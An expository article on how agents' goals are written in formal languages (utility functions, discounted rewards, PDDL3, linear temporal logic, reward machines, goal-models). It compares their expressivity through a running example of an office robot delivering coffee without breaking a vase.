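# Writing agents' goals in a formal language and listing the possible goals

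## What a goal is, and what it means to formalise one

In everyday speech, a goal is whatever a person or machine is trying to bring about. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists often need a more exact definition, and they usually start from a ranking of the ways things could go. They can then formalise a goal by writing its ranking as an expression in a language with fixed rules, for instance as a logical formula, a table of numbers or a computer program. Once goals are expressions, it makes sense to ask how many there are, whether an algorithm could list them, and whether one is simpler than another. Work on these questions draws on decision theory, which studies how preferences should fit together, the theory of computation, and reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from numerical rewards.

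### Agents, environments and histories

An agent is anything that observes its surroundings, called its environment, and acts on them to achieve some end. Under the broader definitions, people, firms and thermostats are all agents. The usual mathematical model divides time into steps. At each step the environment is in some state, the agent takes an action, and the environment moves to a new state, which may depend partly on chance. The whole sequence of states and actions is called a history, or in many papers a "trajectory". A policy is a rule that specifies the agent's action in each situation, or the probability of each action. In a given environment, each policy therefore produces a probability distribution over histories, and judging the policy means judging that distribution.

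Most of what follows uses one small example. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) describes an office laid out as a grid. A robot moves in four directions, picks up coffee when it reaches the coffee machine, hands it over when it reaches a certain office, and breaks any decoration it steps on. Its task is to deliver the coffee without breaking anything. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (2025) still uses this example, as the easiest of five tasks for learning programs. A single vase can replace the decorations.

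*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) gives one successful history for a version without the breakages. The robot starts on square (4,6), goes left to the coffee machine on (3,6), comes back, and goes down two squares to the office on (4,4). If it had gone straight down, it would have ended on the same square with no coffee. So if a state records only the robot's position, the final state is not enough to determine whether the robot succeeded, and the goal has to be defined over histories.

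Delivering the coffee is a final goal here, one the agent pursues for its own sake. Reaching the coffee machine is an instrumental goal, a means to the delivery, and the robot would have no reason to go there if a colleague put a full cup on its tray. Keeping the vase intact could be either kind of goal, since the robot's owner may care about the vase itself or only about the cost of replacing it.

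### From preferences to numbers

A preference order ranks outcomes from worse to better, with ties allowed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) requires the order to be complete, meaning that any two outcomes can be compared, and transitive, meaning that if B ranks at least as high as A, and C at least as high as B, then C ranks at least as high as A. For a finite set of outcomes, the ranking can be represented by numbers, with higher numbers for better outcomes, exactly when both conditions hold.

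Such numbers represent only the order of the outcomes, which is a problem when outcomes depend on chance. For example, a 50/50 gamble between outcomes numbered 2 and 4 averages 3, while one between outcomes numbered 0 and 5 averages 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. Renumbering the best outcome from 5 to 10 keeps the ranking of outcomes the same, but it raises the second gamble's average to 5, so the second now looks better.

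The remedy is to rank lotteries as well, where a lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. For example, the robot's owner might rank "coffee delivered, vase whole" best, "no coffee, vase broken" worst, and an idle robot beside a whole vase somewhere in between. We can find out where by offering her a lottery between the best and worst outcomes and adjusting the odds until she likes the lottery and the idle robot equally. If this happens when the best outcome has a three-quarters chance, and we count the best outcome as 1 and the worst as 0, the idle robot gets 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 0.75. A robot that succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise delivers no coffee and breaks the vase scores 0.9, so it is worth sending out, but one that succeeds only seven times in ten scores 0.7 and should stay idle.

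In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern set out the conditions under which numbers of this kind exist. Their theorem concerns an agent that ranks lotteries, and it rests on four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent that ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, ranks A at least as high as C.
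- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing A and B with the same third lottery C, in the same proportions, never changes which of the two ranks higher.

A ranking satisfies all four if and only if there is a way to assign numbers to outcomes, called a utility function, whose expected value orders the lotteries in the same way. A lottery's expected value is the sum of its outcomes' numbers, each multiplied by the outcome's probability.

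The theorem fixes these numbers only up to a positive scaling and a shift. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) compares them to temperatures, which Celsius and Fahrenheit express equally well. If the scale ran from 1 to 5 instead of 0 to 1, the idle robot would score 4, and every comparison between lotteries would stay the same. So no outcome has an absolute amount of utility, and adding two agents' utilities requires a further assumption. This also matters for counting goals, because infinitely many utility functions represent the same ranking.

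All four axioms have critics. It is doubtful, for example, that everyone must be able to compare a world in which two more people learn to read with one in which two more people reach the age of sixty. Defenders of transitivity reply with the "money pump" argument, in which someone with circular preferences pays a little for each trade around the circle and ends up with what they had at the start, minus the money. Continuity conflicts with many people's feeling that no chance of death, however small, is worth ten dollars, although the same people will accept the small risk of crossing a street to pick up a ten-dollar note.

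The best-known problem concerns independence. In the early 1950s, the French economist Maurice Allais asked people about choices like the following, in which someone draws one of 100 tickets. Many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a lottery that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last. But if those 66 tickets pay nothing under either option, many of the same people prefer 33 tickets that pay $2,500 to 34 that pay $2,400. In each choice, the two options pay the same on those 66 tickets, so switching violates independence, and no utility function over the sums of money yields both choices. Some philosophers conclude that these people are irrational, and others that the axiom is too strong. Either way, a theory that equates goals with utility functions leaves out some preferences that people have.

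### Rewards and discounting

A utility function can judge a whole history at once. Reinforcement learning usually spreads the judgement over the steps. After each action the agent receives a reward, a number that in the standard case depends only on the latest transition: the state before, the action, and the state after. Researchers call such a reward "Markov". The agent tries to make the expected sum of rewards large, and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks the later ones:

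G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Suppose the robot receives a reward of 1 for delivering the coffee, its state records whether it is carrying any, and breaking the vase ends the run with no reward. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, delivery on the fourth step is worth 0.9³, or about 0.73, and delivery on the sixth step is worth about 0.59. If the four-step route passes the vase and has a one-in-ten chance of breaking it, while the six-step route is safe, the short route is worth 0.9 × 0.73, or about 0.66, and is the better choice. With γ = 0.99, the short route is worth about 0.87 and the safe route about 0.95, so the safe route is better. The discount factor here determines how much risk to the vase is acceptable, so it is part of the goal.

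### What makes a language formal

A formal language has a syntax and a semantics. The syntax determines which strings of symbols are well formed. In arithmetic, "2 + 3 = 5" and "2 + 3 = 6" are both well formed, but "+ = 2 5" is not. A program can check this without using the symbols' meanings. The semantics gives each well-formed string a meaning. Under the usual semantics of arithmetic, the first equation is true and the second is false. A goal language is a formal language in which the meaning of each expression is a goal.

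In temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time, the robot's task is roughly *eventually (coffee delivered) and always not (vase broken)*. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) builds such formulas from basic statements about single transitions, joined with "not", "and", "or", "next", "always", "eventually" and "until". Each formula is true or false of each history, and a policy's score is the probability that the formula is true. Two expressions can state the same goal, as "never (vase broken)" and "always not (vase broken)" do, because they are true of exactly the same histories.

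Writing the task down also exposes gaps in it. Under the formula, a robot that stands still and a robot that immediately smashes the vase both score zero. The same tie appears in the reward machine of Toro Icarte and colleagues, a diagram of stages with a reward on each arrow, because breaking a decoration ends the run without reward or penalty. Most people who ask for coffee would surely rank the smashed vase below the idle robot, but a formal expression captures that preference only if it is written in explicitly. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, find the same gap in a textbook grid with a target square and a fire. "Reach the target as fast as possible" picks out the best behaviour but leaves open whether walking into the fire is worse than never leaving the start. They conclude that an adequate account of a task should also allow inferior behaviours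 to be ranked.

### Three things people call "the goal"

People use "the goal" to mean an expression, the ranking that the expression stands for, or whatever inside an agent makes it pursue that ranking. Arguments about goals often go wrong because people switch between these meanings.

Subramani and colleagues distinguish the expression from the policy ordering, which is the ranking of policies that the expression induces in a particular environment. "Deliver the coffee" and "deliver the coffee without breaking the vase" order policies identically in an office with no vase, but differently if there is one. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) avoid this dependence on the environment by defining the goal as a preference order over histories and lotteries of histories. On their account, the goal does not refer to an environment, and the environment only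 limits which histories can occur.

Two robots could bring coffee by the same safe route but use different mechanisms. One stores the formula and plans its path from it. The other follows a fixed list of moves that an engineer worked out in advance. In this office, one ranking describes both equally well, but if the vase is moved to the middle of the route, only the planner goes round it. Decision theorists have a related dispute. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some hold that a utility function measures something real, such as strength of desire, and others that it is merely a convenient way to represent preferences. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is compatible with both views, since it establishes only that a suitable function exists.

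The person who wants a task done is often not the agent that does it. Abel and colleagues call the person Alice and the agent Bob. Alice has a task in mind and writes a reward function, from which Bob, a learning program, is meant to learn the task. The reward function is a way for Alice to convey the task to Bob, but it doesn't settle what a task is. Alice may fail to express what she wants in the reward, and Bob may learn something other than what the reward favours.

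### Why anyone would want goals in this form

One reason to write goals formally is that a machine can check them. Abel and colleagues provide algorithms that take a finite environment and a task, for example a set of acceptable policies, and determine whether any Markov reward function captures the task. If one does, the algorithm returns it. The running time grows polynomially with the size of the problem. No comparable test exists for a request in English. Formal goals can also be compared exactly. Subramani and colleagues compared 17 ways of specifying an objective by the policy orderings that each can produce. Toro Icarte and colleagues had a more practical motive, which was that a learning program can learn from less experience if it has access to the structure of its reward function, such as the two stages of fetching and delivering.

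Other arguments concern every possible agent. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising an expected sum of rewards. The orthogonality thesis, from the literature on advanced AI, is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. To prove or refute a claim about all goals, we first have to define what counts as a goal.

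A formal expression of a goal can be precise and still be the wrong one. Michael Littman and colleagues, quoted by Abel and colleagues, remark on how hard it is to set a sensible penalty for scuffing a wall. Setting one for breaking a vase is hardly easier.

These definitions make four questions about the space of goals precise enough to study. Which goals can and can't a given goal language express? Could an algorithm list all the goals, so that each one eventually appears? Are any goals incompatible with intelligence? And where in this space are human goals, including the ones people leave unstated, such as wanting a vase left intact when they ask for coffee?

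## Languages for writing goals

Planning, program verification and machine learning each have their own notations for goals. The notations below are ordered roughly from least to most expressive, and we can write the office robot's task in all of them. They differ in how much of a history a goal can refer to and in what a computer can do with the goal once it is written.

### A set of acceptable end states

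The simplest goal is a set of end states that count as success. Suppose the state records two facts: whether the coffee is in the office and whether the vase is broken. That makes four kinds of end state, and the goal accepts one of them:

*coffee delivered and not vase broken*

People write a goal as a condition instead of a list of goal states because twenty yes-or-no facts already give more than a million possible states. The condition is easy to check, since a program only has to look at the last state. A search program can also find a plan by working outwards from the starting state until it reaches one that meets the condition.

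The weakness of a goal that specifies only acceptable final states is that it ignores how the agent reaches them. If a broken vase stays broken, checking the vase at the end is enough to detect the damage. But if the robot can buy an identical vase on the way back, it can break the original and still finish in an acceptable state. An owner who is attached to the original needs either a state that records past breakages or a language that can refer to the whole history.

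### Planning languages

PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, is the standard notation for such goals. *Aligning LLM+PDDL Symbolic Plans with Human Objective Specifications through Evolutionary Algorithm Guidance* (2024) describes its two parts. The domain description defines the types of objects, the facts that can be true of them, and the actions, each with preconditions and effects. For instance, the action "pick up coffee" requires the robot to be at the machine and makes "robot has coffee" true. The problem description gives the objects, the initial state and the goal. A program called a planner reads both descriptions and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal.

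In earlier versions of PDDL, a goal could describe only the final state. Gerevini and Long (2005), in *Plan Constraints and Preferences in PDDL3*, added operators that cover the whole sequence of states, such as "always", "sometime", "at most once" and "within" a deadline. A condition without an operator still applies to the final state, so older goals keep their meaning. The new version, PDDL3, also allows preferences, which a plan may violate at a price. The robot's task might look like this:

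```
(:goal (delivered coffee))
(:constraints (and
  (preference vase  (always (not (broken vase))))
  (preference quick (within 6 (delivered coffee)))))
(:metric minimize
  (+ (* 10 (is-violated vase)) (is-violated quick)))
```

A plan is valid if the coffee is in the office at the end. The planner looks for the valid plan with the lowest total penalty, counting 10 points for a broken vase and 1 for lateness. If the owner made the vase line a hard constraint instead of a preference, a plan that broke the vase would be invalid, even if there were no other way to deliver the coffee.

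A small change in how a goal is written can change the goal. Gerevini and Long compare a single preference that every tourist visits Paris with a separate preference for each tourist. The single preference gives the same penalty whether one tourist or fifty miss Paris, while the separate preferences give a penalty for each tourist who misses it. In a corridor full of vases, a single preference that no vase ever breaks would give the robot no reason to avoid breaking the others once it had broken one.

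The weights also have consequences that are easy to overlook. In another of their examples, a worker has to finish three jobs and would like a coffee break, preferably when colleagues take theirs, and time to review a paper. Each hour adds 5 penalty points, missing the sociable break adds 4, missing any break adds 2, and leaving the paper unread adds 1. A four-hour plan with no break and no review scores 27, a six-hour plan with the review and a solitary coffee scores 34, and an eight-hour plan with everything scores 40, so the shortest plan has the lowest total and wins. The penalties for missing both kinds of break and the review add up to only 7 points, so no combination of coffee and reviewing could justify staying an extra hour and a half, which adds 7.5.

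PDDL3 treats a preference as either satisfied or violated, but a writer can express degrees of satisfaction by combining several preferences. *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3* (Gerevini and Long, 2006) describes a competition problem in which trucks buy goods at markets and store them in a depot. For each type of goods, three overlapping preferences have weights of 12, 10 and 8. An empty stock violates all three, for a penalty of 30. The penalty is 12 for one level of stock, 10 for two, 8 for three and zero for four.

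Giving one condition strict priority over another is harder, because the first condition's weight has to exceed anything the robot could save by violating it. For a condition that should always matter more than time, Gerevini and Long suggest adding 1 − 1/time to the metric instead of the time itself. For plans that last at least one time unit, this number is at least 0 but less than 1, so no saving of time can make up for a violation that adds 1 to the metric.

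PDDL3 suits deadlines, safety rules and lists of preferences, and a validator can check any finished plan against them. Preferences can also be passed between planners. *The Metrics Matter! On the Incompatibility of Different Flavors of Replanning* (2014) cites a method that translates simple preferences into optional goals with penalties. But a planner depends on the domain description, so someone has to write down in advance what every action does.

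### Rewards for single steps

Reinforcement learning usually starts without any such description, and the agent learns the effects of its actions by trying them. For the robot, a Markov reward might be 1 when a step delivers the coffee, −5 when a step breaks the vase, and 0 otherwise. A reward of this kind is an easy way to express anything that happens in a single step and can be given a numerical value.

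The agent normally sees only the numbers. Someone has to program the reward function, as Toro Icarte and colleagues point out, but the learning program can query it only for the reward in the current situation. That is enough for Q-learning, a standard method. The program keeps an estimate, for each state and action, of the total discounted reward that will follow. After each step it moves the estimate a little towards

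r + γ × (the best estimate in the new state),

where r is the reward it has just received. In a finite environment, the estimates lead to an optimal policy as long as the program keeps trying every action in every state.

Different reward functions can have the same optimal policies. In 1999 Andrew Ng and colleagues showed that adding γΦ(new state) − Φ(old state) to each reward, for any function Φ of the state, doesn't change which policies are best. The added terms cancel in pairs over an endless run, leaving only −Φ(starting state), which no policy can affect. A programmer can therefore guide the robot early in its training by making Φ larger near the coffee machine, and the best behaviour stays the same.

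Markov rewards have difficulty expressing the order of tasks. Suppose a robot should go to the coffee machine and then to the mail room, and the state records only its position. A robot that has been to the coffee machine and one that has skipped it can both enter the mail room from the same square by the same move. The reward function returns the same number for both, so it either rewards the robot that skipped the coffee machine or fails to reward the one that did the job. A separate reward for reaching the coffee machine doesn't help much, because the robot can collect it repeatedly without ever going to the mail room.

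The usual remedy is to add memory to the state. If the state records whether the robot has been to the coffee machine, the two arrivals become different transitions and can earn different rewards. The robot also needs this memory to choose its actions. At a junction between the two rooms, it should turn towards the coffee machine on its first visit and towards the mail room on its second, and a policy that depends only on position can't do both reliably.

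### Linear temporal logic

Instead of adding memory by hand, we can describe the order of events and let a program work out what to remember. Linear temporal logic, or LTL, is the best-known language for this. "Linear" means that a formula describes a single sequence of moments, and not a tree of possible futures. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, takes only two temporal operators as basic, "next" and "until", and defines "eventually" and "always" from them:

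- *next A* is true at a step if A is true at the following step.
- *A until B* is true if B is true now or later, and A is true at every step before that.
- *eventually B* means *true until B*: B is true now or at some later step.
- *always A* means *not eventually not A*: A is true now and at every later step.

A history satisfies a formula if the formula is true at the history's first step. The robot's formula, "eventually delivered and always not broken", is written F delivered ∧ G ¬broken.

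Operators can be nested, which PDDL3 mostly rules out. *Always eventually (robot at the door)* requires the robot to keep coming back to the door forever. *Eventually always (robot at the door)* requires it to arrive at some point and stay there.

"Coffee first, then mail" can be translated into at least two formulas. The formula *(not mail) until coffee, and eventually mail* forbids the robot from picking up the mail before the coffee. The formula *eventually (coffee and eventually mail)* allows the robot to pick up mail before the coffee, provided it picks up mail again after getting the coffee. Someone who gives the instruction in English may never have thought about the difference.

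LTL describes infinite histories, so observation can never confirm some formulas. Seeing the coffee delivered proves *eventually (coffee delivered)*, and seeing the vase break disproves *always not (vase broken)*, but no finite period of observation can prove that the vase will never break. For tasks that end, researchers often use LTLf, a variant for finite histories. Signal temporal logic, a related language, covers measured quantities and time limits, such as keeping the coffee above 60 degrees for the next five minutes.

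To use a formula, a program translates it into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that change as the history unfolds and record how much of the task remains. The program then runs the automaton alongside the environment and treats each pair of environment state and automaton state as one combined state. If the environment's probabilities are known, an algorithm can compute the policy most likely to satisfy the formula.

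If they are unknown, the agent has to learn, and most methods then turn the formula into rewards. According to Hahn, Perez and colleagues in *Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (2023), a 2014 scheme gave discounted rewards for progress through the automaton, in the hope that the policy with the most reward would also be the most likely to satisfy the formula. In 2019, several of the same researchers found that this can fail. Later schemes come with proofs, but Shao considers them impractical because they need a great deal of experience and it is unclear how to set their main parameters.

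### Reward machines

A reward machine also tracks the history with an automaton, but its author specifies the automaton directly and assigns a reward to each transition. Shao calls LTL declarative, since a formula states what should happen, and reward machines procedural, since they define how to reward it.

The machine has a finite set of states, one of which is the starting state, and some of which may end the run. A separate labelling function looks at each transition in the environment and reports events such as "coffee", "office" or "vase". The event and the machine's current state together determine its next state and the reward. For the robot's task, four states are enough:

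- *No coffee* is the starting state. The event "coffee" leads to *carrying*, and "vase" leads to *vase broken*, both with reward 0.
- In *carrying*, the event "office", without "vase", leads to *delivered* with reward 1. The event "vase" leads to *vase broken* with reward 0.
- *Delivered* ends the run.
- *Vase broken* also ends the run.

Any other event leaves the machine where it is and pays nothing. The successful history from the example without breakages takes the machine through these states:

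| Step | Square reached | Event | Machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (4,6) | none | no coffee | – |
| 1 | (3,6) | coffee | carrying | 0 |
| 2 | (4,6) | none | carrying | 0 |
| 3 | (4,5) | none | carrying | 0 |
| 4 | (4,4) | office | delivered | 1 |

The robot is on square (4,6) twice, but the machine is in a different state each time. The machine's state provides the memory that the Markov reward lacked. If the robot had gone straight down from the start, it would have reached the office while the machine was still in *no coffee* and earned nothing. If the vase had stood on (4,5), the third step would have ended the run. An owner who wants smashing a vase to earn less than staying idle can change the reward on both "vase" arrows from 0 to −1.

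A reward machine for "coffee first, then mail" is a chain of three states with a reward only on the second transition. The reward depends only on the latest transition of the combined state of the environment and the machine, so any standard learning algorithm can work with it. A Markov reward is a reward machine with one state. Because its memory is finite, a reward machine cannot check whether the robot has brought back as many cups as it has delivered if there is no limit on the number of cups.

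Because the learning program can see the machine, it can learn more from each step. In one method from Toro Icarte and colleagues, it works out after every step what would have happened in each of the other machine states. Suppose the robot enters the office before it has found any coffee. Ordinary Q-learning would learn only that going to the office doesn't help it get coffee. The new method also learns how to reach the office, which will be useful once the robot is carrying a cup. When used with Q-learning on a finite problem, the method still converges to an optimal policy.

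A second method treats each arrow as a separate task and learns a policy for it. This can speed up learning, but the overall plan can be worse because each policy is trained to finish only its own part as quickly as possible. For example, if there are two coffee machines, the robot goes to the nearer one, even when the other lies on a shorter route to the office.

### Omega-regular reward machines

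Discounting causes a different problem for goals that never end. Hahn and colleagues describe a robot that patrols the four corner rooms of an office, A, B, C and D. An electrical wire hangs across the path between A and B. The robot can avoid it by going from A to B through D and C and coming back the same way. It can also try to fix the wire to open the shorter route, but the attempt has a one-in-five chance of disabling the robot. If the robot is rewarded for each completed round, it tries to fix the wire.

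To see why, suppose (with invented distances) that each stretch between neighbouring rooms takes ten steps, fixing the wire takes no extra time, and the discount factor is 0.99. A safe round has six stretches and a short round has four. An endless series of safe rounds is worth about 1.22, and an endless series of short rounds about 2.04. The four-in-five chance of surviving reduces the value of the short rounds to about 1.63, which is still more than the value of the safe ones. The short route is also worth more with a discount factor closer to 1, because in the long run it gives 1.5 times as many rounds, or 1.2 times as many on average after allowing for the chance of surviving.

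An omega-regular reward machine adds a condition on the infinite history. Omega-regular conditions are the conditions on infinite sequences that a finite automaton can check. The designer marks some of the machine's arrows as accepting, and a history meets the condition if it passes through accepting arrows infinitely often. The agent first maximises the probability of meeting the condition, then maximises the discounted reward among the policies that achieve that probability. The safe patrol goes on for ever with probability 1 and the risky one with probability 0.8, so the agent chooses the safe patrol whatever the rewards are.

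This makes it easy to write goals that combine a requirement with a preference. For example, the condition can require the robot to deliver both coffee and mail, while the rewards favour fetching the mail first so that the coffee doesn't go cold. Hahn and colleagues also mention a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets, on the assumption that the player wants to finish the race. A designer could make finishing the race the condition and keep the points as rewards.

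With this combination, there may be no best policy. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for each step of work and 0 for each visit to its charger, and has to visit the charger infinitely often. With a discount factor of 0.99, working forever would give a total discounted reward of 100 but violate the condition. A robot that works for 459 steps and then only visits the charger gets just over 99, and it could always get slightly more by working for one more step first. So the condition guarantees that the visits happen, but a very nearly optimal policy can delay them for any length of time. An owner who cares when the visits happen has to add a deadline.

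Hahn and colleagues show that ordinary Q-learning can still find nearly optimal policies. Their method gives each step a small chance of switching off the normal rewards. After the switch, each accepting arrow has a small chance of ending the run with a large bonus. If the bonus is large enough, the program secures it first and only then pursues the normal rewards. They tested the method on nine problems, the largest with 1,254 states, and the slowest run took less than three minutes. Because these problems are small and the method stores a separate estimate for every state and action, the results are little evidence of how it would work on robots with cameras.

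### Programs that score a history

The most flexible approach is to write the goal as a program that reads a whole history and returns a number. For the robot, it might be:

```
if the vase ever breaks:            return -5
if the coffee arrives at step t:    return 10 - t
otherwise:                          return 0
```

A program can count cups, compare averages or look up the price of a vase, but it can also contain mistakes that are hard to see. This program, for example, scores a delivery on the eleventh step at −1, which is less than the robot would get for staying idle.

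Any computer can run the scoring program on a finished history, but finding a policy that scores well is much harder. Subramani and colleagues describe arbitrary functions from histories to numbers as generally intractable to optimise. An algorithm can try policies and keep the better ones, but it has no stages or subgoals to guide its search unless it can extract them from the code. Researchers have also built a narrower scoring language, based on games people invented, that keeps some of that structure.

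A program may also run forever without returning a score, so a goal language of this kind must allow only total programs, which always halt. A program that halts can read only a finite part of an infinite history, so it can't decide whether the vase will stay intact forever, a condition that LTL can state in a few words. Programs are therefore the most expressive of these languages only for finite histories.

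### Agents that take formulas as instructions

Most of the methods above train a new policy for each goal. Some recent work trains a single policy that takes a formula as input, and tests it on formulas that were not used in training. *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (Giuri, Jackermeier and Abate, 2025) translates each LTL formula into an automaton and gives the policy the sequence of conditions along a path through it. For the office robot, the sequence would be "coffee and not vase", followed by "office and not vase". A neural network encodes these conditions for the policy. The method was designed for environments where several basic statements can be true at once, which earlier methods had difficulty handling. It did well in an environment based on chess. A 2026 paper with the same title, by Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues, added a mechanism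 that lets the policy take later subgoals into account while it works on the current one.

It is unclear how much this kind of foresight matters. *One Subgoal at a Time* (2025) presents a method that handles subgoals one at a time. On four formulas in a simulated environment called ZoneEnv, it succeeded in 95% of runs on average, compared with 9% for an earlier method, DeepLTL. On four others, its success rates were between 89% and 95%, while DeepLTL never succeeded. The method's developers ran this comparison themselves, and the wide gap may partly reflect which formulas they chose.

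All of these languages rely on something that recognises coffee and vases. The reward machine used a labelling function that the designer supplied. Pannacci, Fanti and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization*, call it unrealistic to assume that the agent already knows how its raw observations match the symbols. They train a policy to follow LTL instructions and, from the same experience, train a second component to map observations to the symbols. In image-based environments, this method performed about as well as using the correct labels.

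### Goals as models of a desired world

In all these languages, a goal is a way of judging states or histories. The AI researcher Richard Ngo instead suggests in *On Goal-Models* (2026) that an intelligent agent's goal is the same type of thing as its world-model, except that the goal represents how the agent wants the world to be.

One of Ngo's reasons is that scoring works best for goals with simple features, such as the amounts of various goods that a household consumes. A utility function must assign a number to every possible world, so it tends to rely on features that make sense in all of them. Ngo calls such functions "global but shallow" and goal-models "local but deep". An architect who wants to build a great cathedral may know in detail how its parts should fit together, but be unable to say how far a given building falls short, or what chance of one cathedral would be as good as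 a given chance of another. The architect's preferences are then incomplete, in the terms of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem.

Ngo also points to systems that steer, such as a rocket locked on to a target. The rocket keeps checking whether it is on course and corrects itself, without calculating how bad it would be to miss in each direction. Ngo thinks people who are close to their goals often work similarly, like a chief executive who tries to keep a company growing steadily. The idea draws on predictive processing, a theory that treats both beliefs and goals as models that generate predictions. On this view, it makes sense to ask how far apart a belief and a goal are, and to describe an agent as reducing that distance.

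Steering fits less well when the goal is far away. Ngo gives the example of a school student who wants to run a major company. The student first has to choose between plans by their chances of success, which looks much more like ordinary expected utility. Ngo suggests that the standards for such choices may come from another kind of steering, in which people keep adjusting their lives to fit their picture of themselves. This is plausible for some career choices, but it doesn't explain how the student should weigh a likely small success against an unlikely large one.

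Goal-models can probably be written in some formal language, since a model that generates predictions can be a computer program, although running it would produce a description of a world rather than a score. A commenter on the essay compares the difference between a goal-model and a utility function to the difference between a program's source code and a table of its outputs. Two agents could rank the same options in the same way and still have different goal-models, and the commenter expects the difference to show when one of an agent's basic concepts turns out to be mistaken. The proposal is therefore mainly a claim about the mechanism inside an agent, and a utility function could still summarise what the agent prefers in a limited set of situations.

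Another commenter offers the decision transformer as a working example. This program learns to predict how games unfold, then makes the moves it predicts for a player who goes on to win. It plays reasonably well without a utility function, but it doesn't reliably choose the move most likely to lead to a win.

Ngo calls the idea "fairly inchoate" because he doesn't know exactly what a world-model is. Goal-models therefore don't yet have an agreed syntax or a rule for deciding when two of them represent the same goal.

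## What each language can and cannot express

An expression in any of these goal languages ranks the agent's policies in a given environment, so Subramani and colleagues compare the languages by the rankings, or policy orderings, they can produce. They define one language as at least as expressive as another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every policy ordering that the other can.

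The definition covers the whole ranking of policies because agents in training often never reach the best one and still have to learn which of the others are better.

In another respect the definition is lenient, since the writer can choose a new expression for each environment. Abel and colleagues prove that for some tasks a suitable Markov reward function exists in each of several environments, but no single function works in all of them. A designer who doesn't know which environment the agent will be in may therefore be unable to write a suitable reward, even for a task that counts as expressible in every environment.

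### Choices that depend on each other

Suppose an office has two rooms, each with a left door and a right door, and every door leads to the other room. A robot is equally likely to start in either room. Its owner wants it to use the left door in one room and the right door in the other, but doesn't mind which room gets which door. If we name each policy by its choice in room 1 and then room 2, "left, right" and "right, left" are acceptable, while "left, left" and "right, right" are not. Logicians call this pattern "exclusive or".

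No Markov reward makes the two acceptable policies optimal without making the others optimal too. Suppose "left, right" and "right, left" are both optimal. Because the robot can start in either room, an optimal policy must do as well as possible from both. One optimal policy goes left in room 1 and the other goes right, so both doors must be best choices there, and the same holds in room 2. A policy that makes a best choice in every state is optimal, so "left, left" and "right, right" are optimal too.

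A weaker requirement, that both acceptable policies score higher than both unacceptable ones, also can't be met. At every step the robot is equally likely to be in either room, so a policy's expected return is proportional to the sum of the rewards for the doors it chooses in the two rooms. The two acceptable policies use each of the four doors once between them, and so do the two unacceptable ones. The two pairs therefore have the same total return, which would be impossible if both acceptable policies scored higher. The weaker requirement does help with some tasks. If the owner objected only to "right, right", a reward of 1 for each left door and 0 for each right door would give "left, left" a total of 2, the two mixed policies 1 each, and "right, right" 0.

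The same problem arises with a goal that may seem more realistic, wanting an agent to be consistent. For example, an owner may not care whether a robot passes people on the left or the right, as long as it does the same in every corridor. Abel and colleagues give the example of always moving in the same direction on a grid.

Skalse and Abate state in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) that a set of policies is the set of optimal policies for some Markov reward exactly when we can define it by listing the allowed actions in each state and including every policy that takes only those actions. A reward of 0 for allowed actions and −1 for all others then makes exactly those policies optimal. The list for one state can't depend on what the agent does in another, and the lists can't require an agent to act at random. If rock, paper and scissors are all allowed, always playing rock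 is as good as playing each a third of the time.

Abel and colleagues also estimated how often rewards fail. They drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, most with four states and three actions, and tested whether a Markov reward could capture each set. In nearly every setting, some sets failed this test, and the share that passed fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Because the sets were random, the results don't show how often rewards fail for goals that people have.

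To run the test, an algorithm computes how often the agent makes each transition under each policy it checks, giving later transitions less weight. A policy's expected return is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by that transition's unknown reward. The requirement that one policy beat another is therefore a linear inequality in the rewards, and standard methods can find rewards that satisfy all the inequalities or show that none exist. The algorithm only needs to compare the acceptable policies with those that differ from them in a single action.

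Languages with memory can express the two-room goal. A reward machine can store which kind of door the robot last used and give a reward of 1 whenever it uses the other kind next. In LTL, the goal is that a right door always follows a left one, and vice versa.

### Certainty and small risks

LTL and rewards also treat small risks differently. Suppose the robot should stay on a marked path forever and can't get back on once it slips off. Each policy has a fixed chance *e* of slipping off at each step. Under the formula *always (on the path)*, a policy's score is the probability that it never slips. This score is 1 if e = 0, but 0 for any e above 0, because the probability of lasting n steps is then (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks towards 0 as n grows.

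Now suppose that the robot instead earns a reward of 1 for every step that it begins on the path, with a discount factor of 0.9. Its expected return is

1 + 0.9(1 − e) + 0.9²(1 − e)² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.9(1 − e)).

This is 10 for a perfect policy and only a little less for a nearly perfect one:

| Chance of slipping per step | Formula: on the path for ever | Expected return | Formula: on the path for 100 steps |
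|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.000001 | 0 | 9.9999 | 0.9999 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 9.17 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.82 | almost 0 |

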